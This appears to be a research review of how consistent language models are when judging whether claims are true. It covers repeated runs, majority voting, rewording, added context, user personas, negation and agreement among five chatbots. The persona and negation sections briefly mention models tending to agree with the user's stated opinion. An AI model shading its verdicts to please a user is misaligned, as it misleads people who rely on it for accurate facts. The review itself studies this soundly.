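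Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) argue in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that greedy decoding does not solve the problem of inconsistency. They say that one output is still only one sample of what the model might have produced, and that fixed settings just repeat that sample. They call this "fixed randomness".

Greedy decoding isn't a random draw, but when a model reasons before answering, repeated greedy runs can still misrepresent the verdict it usually reaches. For example, a model might begin its reasoning in one of three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and leads to True, while the other two have probabilities of 35% and 25% and both lead to False. Ordinary sampling would give False in 60% of runs, but greedy decoding would take the first path every time, so ten runs would all give True.

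A test of self-consistency should use the settings that the model's users will have. Someone typing into a chatbot usually can't choose the temperature, so a perfect score at temperature zero would be weak evidence that the replies they get are consistent.

### Early tests of true-or-false verdicts

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now several generations old. It used 600 statements, 100 from each of six world regions, and half were true. The false statements came from the news agency AFP's fact-checking service, and the true ones from established newspapers. The researchers asked the models about each statement five times. The models had no web search and had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear" without explanation.

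They measured stability by mode frequency, the share of runs that give a statement's most common verdict. At a temperature of zero, every version had a high average mode frequency. As the temperature rose, both GPT-4 versions stayed fairly steady, while the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 became much less consistent.

Mode frequency gives higher numbers than pairwise agreement for the same data. If five runs split four to one, mode frequency is 80% but pairwise agreement is 60%. With three labels and five runs, mode frequency can't fall below 40%, even for a model that picks labels at random. An average mode frequency of 95% might mean that a quarter of the statements split four to one and the rest were unanimous. Pairwise agreement would then be 90% and the unanimity rate 75%.

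Other researchers report the unanimity rate itself. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, counts a model as consistent on a claim only when all three of its runs give the same verdict.

### Larger models repeat themselves more often

Pinhanez and colleagues asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times, at three temperatures. One of their tests, MMLU-Redux, covers general knowledge and offers four possible answers, so it is similar to choosing among truth labels. They counted a model as "sure" of a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times.

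| Model | Temperature | Questions it was "sure" of | Correct when "sure" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% |
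| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% |

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The larger models were far more consistent, but Pinhanez and colleagues warn that these models were also more likely to have seen the test questions in training. A model that has memorised the answers would repeat them reliably but would not be as reliable on a new claim.

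At a temperature of 0.3, the larger Llama model was also consistently wrong ("sure" of a wrong answer) on 18% of questions and "unsure" on only about 2%, so almost none of its errors would have shown up as disagreement between runs. For the smaller model, consistency was a better guide to accuracy, especially at a temperature of 1, where the few answers that stayed the same across ten runs were nearly always right.

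The nine-in-ten rule is lenient. A model that gave its usual answer only 90% of the time would still meet it on 74% of questions, although Pinhanez and colleagues describe the rule as equivalent to a success rate of 99%.

More recent models can be even more consistent, though this varies with the task. *CausalDS* (2026) had three models attempt 45 data-science tasks ten times each, and compared how often at least one of several attempts succeeded with how often all of them did. For GPT-6 Astra the two figures were close, so repeating a task rarely changed the outcome. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B the gap was wide by five attempts. Astra was less consistent on tasks that called for a numerical range, where its worst attempts got much worse as the number of attempts grew.

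*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models for failures on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when credit required success across repeated attempts and variants. A fall of roughly this size is unsurprising, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so written claims might produce fewer failures.

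*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) comes closer to testing truth verdicts because it includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The researchers measured test–retest reliability, or how well repeated answers match, both in the chatbot and through the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs.

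| Model | Reliability on TruthfulQA, API | Reliability on TruthfulQA, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 95.6% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 99.3% | 97.6% |

Both GPT models were less reliable in the chatbot than through the API on all nine of the study's benchmarks, although some gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, where GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 95.9% to 77.5%. Researchers normally use the API because it is convenient, so their figures may overstate consistency for chatbot users.

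### Models as graders

Researchers also use language models to grade text written by other models. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on several grading tasks. In the task most like fact-checking, each model read an article and its summary, then labelled the summary consistent or inconsistent with the article. The α between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3.

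With two labels, chance agreement is at least 50%, so these values imply pairwise agreement of at least 66%, 81% and 89%. For comparison, Abercrombie and colleagues found that crowd workers repeated 72.6% of their own entailment labels after two weeks, though the workers' task was probably harder.

The summary results should transfer reasonably well to truth verdicts when the evidence is supplied, as it was for FEVER's annotators. However, they don't include the variation that comes from searching for evidence, and they come from fairly small models that newer ones have outperformed.

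Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on MT-Bench transfer less well to truth verdicts. In this task, a model judges which of two chatbot conversations is better, or whether they tie. Qwen3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in 61.3% of cases, so any two runs agreed between 61% and 74% of the time on average. But two conversations can be about equally good, and a model that switches between them hasn't contradicted itself about a fact. The same models were much steadier when grading a summary's factual consistency than its fluency.

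Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's task has a similar limitation. Their graders chose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated every choice 100 times. In a preliminary test with three graders, the researchers calculated agreement between the graders separately for each repetition. It ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, although half the values lay between 0.40 and 0.47. A study that runs each model once could, with bad luck, report almost any level of agreement between them. The same risk applies to truth verdicts, at least when the set of claims is small.

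Their main statistic, McDonald's omega (ω), is less suitable for judging single verdicts. It estimates how much of the variation in the combined results of all the runs reflects a stable underlying judgment. If every run is equally informative and any two runs have a correlation of r, the formula for n runs simplifies to:

ω = nr / (nr + 1 − r)

If the correlation between runs is only 0.2, 100 runs give an ω of 20/20.8, or 0.96. That is the reliability of the total across all 100 runs, but a user who asks once gets a verdict with a reliability of 0.2.

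### Stable averages, unstable verdicts

Many studies repeat a whole test and report how much the average score changed. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) did this with questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. Across five runs, no model's accuracy varied by more than 1.6 percentage points under any one prompt, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on a lucky run, but much weaker evidence that the models gave the same answers to individual questions.

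A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same across runs even when many of its verdicts change. Suppose a model checks 1,000 true-or-false claims and has an 80% chance of being right about each one, independently in every run. Five runs will be unanimous on only about 33% of the claims. Yet accuracy will be close to 80% every time, typically varying by about 1.3 percentage points, because verdicts that change from right to wrong roughly cancel out those that change from wrong to right.

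Counting the verdicts that change between runs also gives researchers a baseline for other comparisons. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used this baseline when they asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. They took 190 documents that mentioned dates and changed every year to 2026. For each of the three leading models, the new dates changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on either the prose or the ideas, no more than rerunning the original prompt did. Without the reruns, the researchers might have attributed these changes to the dates.

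### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to measure how verdicts change over weeks, which repeated runs on one afternoon can't show. For its public benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the replies with benchmark answers and scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

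The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the central misinformation. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Ten weeks of daily questions would produce about 1,540 replies from each chatbot, so a handful of clear failures suggests that serious ones were uncommon. But "a handful" isn't a rate of agreement, so it can't be compared with a κ or a percentage from a panel of fact-checkers.

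Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency broadly, as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways. This covers self-consistency, paraphrase consistency and changes over weeks, which have different causes. The word "materially" allows for harmless differences in wording, but someone has to decide which differences are harmless. For example, dropping a caveat about Scotland might materially change an answer for a reader in Glasgow but not for one in London. Full Fact found that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

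Some verdicts should change over ten weeks because the facts change. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Scoring timeliness separately from consistency helps catch answers that stay the same when they should have changed.

### Telling random change from drift and updating

A chatbot that gives a wrong verdict on Sunday and a right one on Monday may have found new information, or Sunday's error may have been due to random variation in its replies. Asking again on Tuesday would help distinguish these explanations. So would asking several times on the same day, since the facts and the model are unlikely to change between runs a few minutes apart.

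Even with one reply a day, the pattern of changes is informative. Suppose that a chatbot answers a question for 70 days and gives each of two verdicts on about half of them:

| Pattern of verdicts | Neighbouring days that differ | All pairs of days that differ |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting change, halfway through | 1% | 51% |
| A coin toss every day | About 50% | About 50% |

Pairwise agreement over the whole period is about the same in both cases. Comparing each day's verdict with the next day's distinguishes them, because a lasting change creates a disagreement between only one pair of consecutive days.

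A lasting change in a model's verdict is probably legitimate updating if the facts changed, but it is drift if they didn't. The likely causes of drift are a new version of the model or different search results. To tell these causes apart, a researcher can save the pages the model found and send them to an older, dated version through the API. If the older version still gives the old verdict with the new pages, the new version is the more likely cause.

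Running the model several times a day would also measure how much of the disagreement between runs is random. If two runs differ on 6% of claims when they are minutes apart and on 16% when they are weeks apart, the extra ten percentage points come from updating or drift. A researcher can then check whether new evidence justified each change in a claim's usual verdict.

Newer versions of a model don't always give more accurate verdicts. Mirza and colleagues tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 over the same few months and found the March version more accurate. Because they requested each version by date, new information on the web can't explain the difference. Ordinary ChatGPT users at the time couldn't choose between the two versions.

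### Taking a majority vote

A developer can make verdicts steadier by running each claim several times and reporting the most common label. Suppose there are two labels and one run gives the usual verdict 80% of the time. Two single runs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A vote of five gives the usual verdict whenever at least three runs do, which has a probability of:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942

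Two separate votes of five therefore match with probability 0.942² + 0.058², or about 89%.

| One run gives the usual verdict | Two single runs match | Two votes of three match | Two votes of five match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 80% of the time | 68% | 81% | 89% |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 54% | 57% |

Majority voting helps least on the claims where a model's verdicts vary most. When a model is almost evenly split on a claim, five runs are too few to reliably identify its usual verdict.

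The calculation is the same if the usual verdict is wrong. A user who asks once about a claim that the model gets wrong 80% of the time has a 20% chance of seeing the right answer. Taking the majority verdict from five answers lowers that chance to 6%. Voting can therefore raise self-consistency on every claim while making the verdicts less accurate on some of them.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the overall accuracy of single runs, a vote of three runs and greedy decoding in the summary task. They calculated overall accuracy by averaging the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

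| Model | Single run, average | Vote of three | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting across the three runs helped each model by one to three points, so most of the errors must have occurred in at least two runs. Greedy decoding did slightly worse than an average single run, even though it would make the verdicts look perfectly consistent.

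Mirza and colleagues concluded instead that a single run at a low temperature was as reliable as a majority vote. This may be because their models gave a label immediately, in which case the highest-scoring label is also the one that would win most votes. When a model reasons first, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 can, greedy decoding follows one line of reasoning, while a vote draws on several. Voting is probably the better choice for a reasoning model if the developer has the resources for the extra runs.

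The reliability of a vote also depends on how independent the runs are. If all five use the same misleading web page, they may all return the same wrong verdict. Having each run do its own search would vary the evidence more but make the individual verdicts less consistent.

A developer who uses voting should publish the split along with the winning label, because "False" alone doesn't show whether the runs were unanimous or nearly tied. In the 80% example, about a quarter of the votes would end three to two, and a newsroom could send those claims to a human fact-checker.

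## What happens to a verdict when the wording or setting changes

A model that gives the same verdict every time it sees a prompt can still change its verdict when the prompt changes slightly. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh, in *Take (No) Chances*, tested Google's Gemma model on a claim about Swiss unemployment, using ten prompts that varied what the user said about themselves. Gemma gave the same verdict in all ten runs of each prompt, but the verdict was False for four prompts and True for six, so verdicts from two different prompts matched only 47% of the time.

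### Building and checking the variants

To measure this kind of change, researchers write variants of a claim or prompt, check that the variants work as intended, and count how often the verdict differs from the expected one. Some variants, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence before the claim, should not change the verdict, while others should change it in a known way. For example, if "Paris is in France" is true, "Paris is not in France" must be false.

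Supposed paraphrases need to be checked because a model may be right to change its verdict if the new wording means something else. One way to check two sentences is to look for a situation in which one would be true and the other false. Obama's 2014 sentence would be true and his 2012 advertisement false if women earned 77 cents overall for every dollar men earned, but women and men in equal jobs were paid equally.

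Faulty paraphrases can be common. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, had graduate students compare 100 questions with computer-written rewordings, and a single rewording kept the original meaning 83% of the time. Suppose that a test includes the other 17% and that a model changes its answer on 60% of them (an invented figure). The measured failure rate is then:

0.83 × (failure rate on good paraphrases) + 0.17 × 0.60

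| Failure rate on good paraphrases | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 40% | 43% |

Faulty paraphrases distort the results of consistent models most and make little difference for erratic ones. This may explain why filtering paraphrases had little effect in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) cut a set of 8,956 paraphrased questions to 3,962, using a paraphrase-detection program and then a manual check. One small model's answers to two versions of a question agreed 35.0% of the time before the cut and 37.6% afterwards. The change may also have been small because the filtering removed many sound paraphrases, as the program kept only the six it ranked highest for each question.

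A test can also overstate a model's consistency if its paraphrases are almost copies of the original. When Yu and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B for rewordings, an AI judge found that 98.7% kept the meaning, but the rewordings scored about half as high for variety as those from a model trained for the task. A model could pass such a test and still change its verdict when a claim is worded the way people actually phrase it.

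Researchers also need to separate the effect of new wording from ordinary variation between runs. Raj and colleagues found that GPT-3's answers to paraphrases agreed with one another 62.2% of the time under greedy decoding, but 54.0% under random sampling. Rerunning the original prompt, as Desai and colleagues did, provides a baseline.

### Rewording the claim

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. They gave all six versions to 34 models, which always chose their most probable answer. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions for 70% to 85% of the questions.

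This is a unanimity rate, so it falls as researchers add paraphrases. Given the ways six answers can split, pairwise agreement must have been between about 81% and 95%.

These averages probably overstate how consistent most of the models were. Six of the 34 scored 22% to 27% on every test, about what guessing would achieve, and their scores were almost identical. That would happen if they picked the same option number for every question. If so, they were perfectly consistent, and the other 28 models gave the same answer each time on only about 64% to 82% of questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

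Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. They took the steady fall in unanimity as a sign that the paraphrases kept their meaning. But adding a version can never reduce the number of different answers, so faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the tests, the task is to choose the right ending to an unfinished passage, so completing the passage could change the question.

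Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, including 28 of the 34 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the original questions in training. Testing models on published fact-checks could inflate scores in the same way, since a model may have learned an outlet's verdict along with its exact wording of the claim.

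Yu and colleagues deliberately looked for rewordings that cause errors. They trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions and rewarded it when a second model, which had answered the original correctly, got the paraphrase wrong. An AI judge first had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. They then tried the rewordings on other models. These are the failure rates on TruthfulQA, the test based on popular misconceptions, for questions that each model had originally answered correctly:

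| Model | One rewording causes an error | At least one of five causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 failed somewhat more often on two other sets of questions, with error rates of 8.3% and 9.9% for one rewording. Its errors were concentrated on certain questions. If each rewording had a separate 6.2% chance of causing an error, at least one of five rewordings would have caused one on 27% of questions.

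Faulty paraphrases that got past the AI judge could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2%, but not for most of Qwen2.5-7B's 45.5%. Even if the judge had accepted all of the 17% that people rejected, and every one had caused an error, 28 percentage points would remain. However, the paraphrases were unusually awkward, because the instructions for writing them suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Ordinary users' wording would probably cause fewer errors.

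These failure rates count only changes from right to wrong, but rewording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In a separate test with up to eight paraphrases per question, Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the paraphrases correctly. It got every version right for 6% of the questions and at least one version right for 38%.

### Adding irrelevant context

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) kept each question's wording the same but put a sentence in front of it. The sentence had to be on the same topic but give no information about the answer. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Each of 16 models answered each question 30 times with added sentences and 30 times without.

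Their measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3), compares the two sets of answers:

C3 = 1 − (distance between the two distributions of answers)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and can't exceed 1. For truth verdicts, a simple choice would be the share of verdicts that would have to change to make the two sets match. If a model called a claim False in 27 of 30 runs without an added sentence and in 18 of 30 with one, the distance would be 9/30 and C3 would be 0.7. Wu and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a more general distance that also works for free-text answers.

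C3 can't replace self-consistency. If a model chose each verdict by coin toss, with or without the added sentence, the two distributions would be nearly the same and C3 would be close to 1, but a user who asked twice would often get different verdicts.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether C3 could predict which answers were correct. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

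| Test | Agreement between repeated runs | Agreement between paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

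C3 did better than repeated runs on all six tests, though sometimes only slightly. By a second measure, however, repeated runs were better at picking out the wrong answers on FActScore. None of the three methods worked well on the statistics questions, partly because the models gave the same wrong answers to many of them in every setting.

Agreement between paraphrases was the weakest predictor on every test. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to paraphrases that accidentally change the question. Adding a sentence instead avoids that problem, but the sentence may hint at the answer. For example, "Politicians often exaggerate statistics" is relevant to the 77-cent claim but isn't neutral.

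### Telling the model who is asking

Whether a claim is true does not depend on who asks about it, so the verdict should not change with the user's stated identity or opinion. The explanation can reasonably change, since a teenager and an economist may need different background.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated the request 100 times, each time with a description of a different invented American that included age, sex and occupation. A program then scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. The average score was 0.8656, and individual models ranged from 0.7896 to 0.9065. Replies about the leaders of the G7 countries were the most similar, at 0.8953, and replies about the job market were the least similar, at 0.7865.

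These scores aren't agreement rates for verdicts. Two replies can list different facts that are all true, and Raj and colleagues point out that two texts can be similar in meaning and still be inconsistent. A model might also sensibly give a nurse and a welder different facts about the job market. Banyas and colleagues used the models' default temperature, so some of the differences would probably have appeared without a change of persona. They don't report how similar the replies were when the same persona asked the same question twice.

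The Swiss study is more useful here because it collected verdicts and repeated every prompt. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh chose three claims that share most of their words but don't all have the same answer:

| Claim | Correct verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly half of all foreigners in Switzerland are unemployed | False | 100% |
| At least half of the unemployed foreigners are from outside the EU | False | 71.2% |
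| Nearly half of all unemployed people in Switzerland are foreigners | True | 10.2% |

Some prompts contained only the question. Others added an opinion about migration, or presented the user as a journalist writing a story or as a voter considering a proposal to limit Switzerland's population. Each of these three types came in neutral, pro-immigration and anti-immigration versions. There were 30 prompts in all, and five models answered each one ten times at a temperature of zero. Of the 1,493 usable outputs, 60.4% were correct.

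| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 66.7% |
| With an opinion about migration | 56.9% |
| From a journalist | 53.7% |
| From a voter | 68.4% |

The accuracy of one model, Mixtral, fell from 100% on the plain questions to 52.2% when the user was a journalist. Random variation can't explain gaps like this, because on average 99% of the repeated runs gave a prompt's usual verdict.

It is much less certain that journalists would get worse answers on other claims. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh found a statistically significant difference between prompt types, but they counted ten nearly identical replies as ten independent observations. Counting each combination of prompt and model once would reduce the sample to about 150 and the chi-squared statistic from 25.2 to about 2.5, well below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The voter prompts also named a real ballot proposal,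 which may have supplied helpful context.

Accuracy was 60.7% for pro-immigration prompts, 58.3% for neutral ones and 62.9% for anti-immigration ones, and these differences were not significant. But average accuracy could hide a tendency to agree with the user. A model with this tendency might rate more of the claims True when the user opposes immigration, which would lower its accuracy on the false claims and raise it on the true one. The share of True verdicts would be a better measure of this tendency.

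Another model, Qwen, answered False to all three claims in every prompt and every run. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent, and its 66.7% accuracy was the highest of the five models. Because two of the three claims were false, a program that always answered False would have scored the same. The true claim, about the share of foreigners among Switzerland's unemployed, seems to have been hard for all five models. Foreigners made up 53.2% of the registered unemployed at the end of 2023, but nearly a third of the wrong replies to this claim gave a different figure, typically between 20% and 33%.

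### Changing the language

Vziatysheva and Makhortykh suggest that the models may have missed the Swiss figures because the detailed statistics typically appear in the national languages. They also cite Quelle and Bovet, who found that models checked claims more accurately when the claims were translated into English. Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the gap may differ for current models.

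A difference in accuracy also doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed. To measure that directly, researchers could have a bilingual speaker confirm the translations, then submit each claim in two languages and count the mismatched verdicts. If the model has web search, it may find different evidence in each language, so researchers would need to run the test both with live search and with the same saved pages for both languages.

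### Negating and combining claims

Logical tests can reveal errors without an answer key. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, applied three rules to models' verdicts:

| Form | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation get opposite verdicts | Both are True |
| "A and B" | True only if A and B are both True | A is True, B is False, "A and B" is True |
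| "A or B" | False only if A and B are both False | A is True, "A or B" is False |

A model that calls both a claim and its negation true must be wrong about one of them. If it gives the same verdict to both statements in 20% of claim-negation pairs, its average error rate across claims and negations is at least 10%.

Ghosh and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model from 2023, would accept both a fact and its opposite. They made the opposites by replacing the object of a fact, which doesn't always produce a true negation. For example, replacing "physics" with "chemistry" in "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics" produces another true claim, so a model should accept both.

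The wording of a negative question can also mislead. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a larger version of Llama 2 answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism, and also when asked "Is an albatross not an organism?" In English, the second question can invite agreement that an albatross is an organism. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that negated questions can encourage a model to agree with the user, so it uses pairs of questions that begin "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

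Newer models still have trouble with negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 groups of logically related questions, all checked by hand. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the groups and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. For nested negation, such as "it is not true that no one left", GPT-5.4 was only 50% consistent. Explicit reasoning helped with nested negation but introduced errors with words such as "all" and "some", and overall consistency stayed at 86.6%.

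*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, prompts with and without a negation that should have changed the answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. These results suggest that a model can overlook a "not" in a claim, but they aren't failure rates for truth verdicts, because the models had to produce their own answers rather than judge a claim.

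Some violations of the rule for "A and B" are understandable. A model might assign a 60% probability to each of two unrelated claims and label both True. The probability that both are true is 36%, so the model could reasonably label the combined claim False. At least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, even though each was the best guess for its own question.

The rules also fit a True–False scale much better than a graded one. A statement and its negation can both deserve Half True if each leaves out important context, and an outlet may give Half True to a statement with one true part and one false part. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that logical checks can miss misleading claims, because people routinely draw conclusions that don't strictly follow. For example, someone who hears the 77-cent statistic may well take it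 as a claim about equal work.

### Giving the same tests to people

Researchers could run all these tests on human fact-checkers, but the Upwork fact-checkers and those in Aslett and colleagues' study rated only one version of each article. The agreement measured among them therefore doesn't show how often a professional's verdict would change with the wording, the language, the identity of the person asking or the addition of a "not".

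Aslett and colleagues found that people who copied a false article's headline or web address into a search engine were more likely to get unreliable results. This is indirect evidence about the effect of wording, since a fact-checker who copies a claim's wording could be affected in the same way.

Allen and colleagues came closer to testing a change in context, because they showed the publisher's name to only half of their crowd workers. But a publisher's reputation is evidence about an article's accuracy, so raters had good reason to consider it. A fair comparison with C3 would require adding information that a fact-checker should ignore.

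Fact-checkers would probably remember a claim if they saw it twice, so a test of rewording should give different versions to different people. In the Upwork panel, two fact-checkers who saw the same wording disagreed on 37% of claims. If they disagreed on 40% when they saw different wordings, the rewording would account for about three percentage points. Researchers could compare that with the extra disagreement that rewording causes between runs of a model.

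## How often different models agree with one another

The most detailed test of how often models agree comes from Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) gave five models the same claims in July 2026 and compared their verdicts. Nobody had worked out the correct answers, so the results show how often the models agreed, not how often they were right.

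### The July 2026 study

The researchers took the 1,000 most recent eligible claims from Lenz's users, all submitted in May 2026 or later. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. The prompt included the claim's date and five labels, from True to False, each with a one-line definition. Each model wrote a few sentences of reasoning, chose a label and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

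Claude Fable 5 gave no usable answer for 145 claims, so the researchers substituted Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Three claims still lacked a full set of verdicts, which left 997 for the analysis. About 14% of the verdicts listed under Fable 5 are from Opus 4.8.

| Verdicts on a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 365 | 37% |
| Four the same | 246 | 25% |
| Three the same | 274 | 27% |
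| No label chosen by three or more | 112 | 11% |

Lenz's headline result is that the models disagree on 63% of claims, meaning that the five models did not all give the same label. This figure depends on the number of models compared. The average pair of models matched on also 63% of claims, by coincidence, so a user who switched from one model to another would get a different label about 37% of the time. Gemini and Grok matched most often (76%), and Gemini and Sonar least often (49%).

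Most of the disagreements were small:

| Largest gap between any two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps (True and False) | 34 | 3% |

23% of claims had verdicts at least two steps apart. The figure was highest for health claims (30%) and lowest for history (13%).

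Ordinal α was 0.77, which is in the range where Krippendorff accepts only tentative conclusions. Based on the published label counts, chance agreement was 31%, so nominal α would be about 0.47. The nominal figure is the one comparable to an unweighted κ.

If each claim has exactly one correct label, at least 23% of the verdicts were wrong, even if the most common label for each claim was always right. If two neighbouring labels can both be correct, an error is certain only for the 232 claims where verdicts were more than one label apart, and the minimum share of wrong verdicts falls to 5%.

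### The middle of the scale

The models were often unanimous when most of them chose True or False, and rarely when most of them chose anything else.

| Majority verdict | Claims | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

Jordanov and colleagues offer two explanations. Claims with a well-established answer may simply be easier, or the models may draw the lines between labels in different places. The second explanation gets some support from how often each model used the labels:

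| Model | True or Mostly True | Mostly False or False | Any of the three middle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 28% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 28% | 16% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 60% | 27% | 56% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 25% | 24% |

The models leaned towards true or false about equally often, but Sonar used the middle labels more than three times as often as Gemini. Such differences in label use limit how much two models can agree. Gemini labelled 60% of claims True and Sonar 32%, so they could both label the same claim True in at most 32% of cases. Adding the equivalent limits for the other labels gives a maximum of 59% agreement, even if the two models ranked every claim in the same order. Their actual agreement was 49%.

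Different habits needn't mean different definitions of "mostly", however. Sonar Deep Research always searches in several steps, and may find caveats that Gemini misses.

### Stated confidence

The models gave 76% of their verdicts a confidence score of 9 or 10, and average confidence ranged from 8.2 for Fable 5 to 9.5 for Gemini. They agreed much less on confidence (ordinal α of 0.44) than on verdicts, and on 21% of claims two confidence scores were at least three points apart. An 8 from one model therefore doesn't mean the same as an 8 from another. Gemini gave a 9 or 10 to 96% of claims but gave 24 plain True or False verdicts a confidence of 1, so it may sometimes have used the scale incorrectly.

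Jordanov and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether the others will agree. But the lowest of the five scores was a good sign:

| Lowest confidence among the five | Claims | Any disagreement | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 149 | 86% | 54% |
| 7 or 8 | 397 | About 85% | About 35% |
| 9 or 10 | 451 | 36% | 3% |

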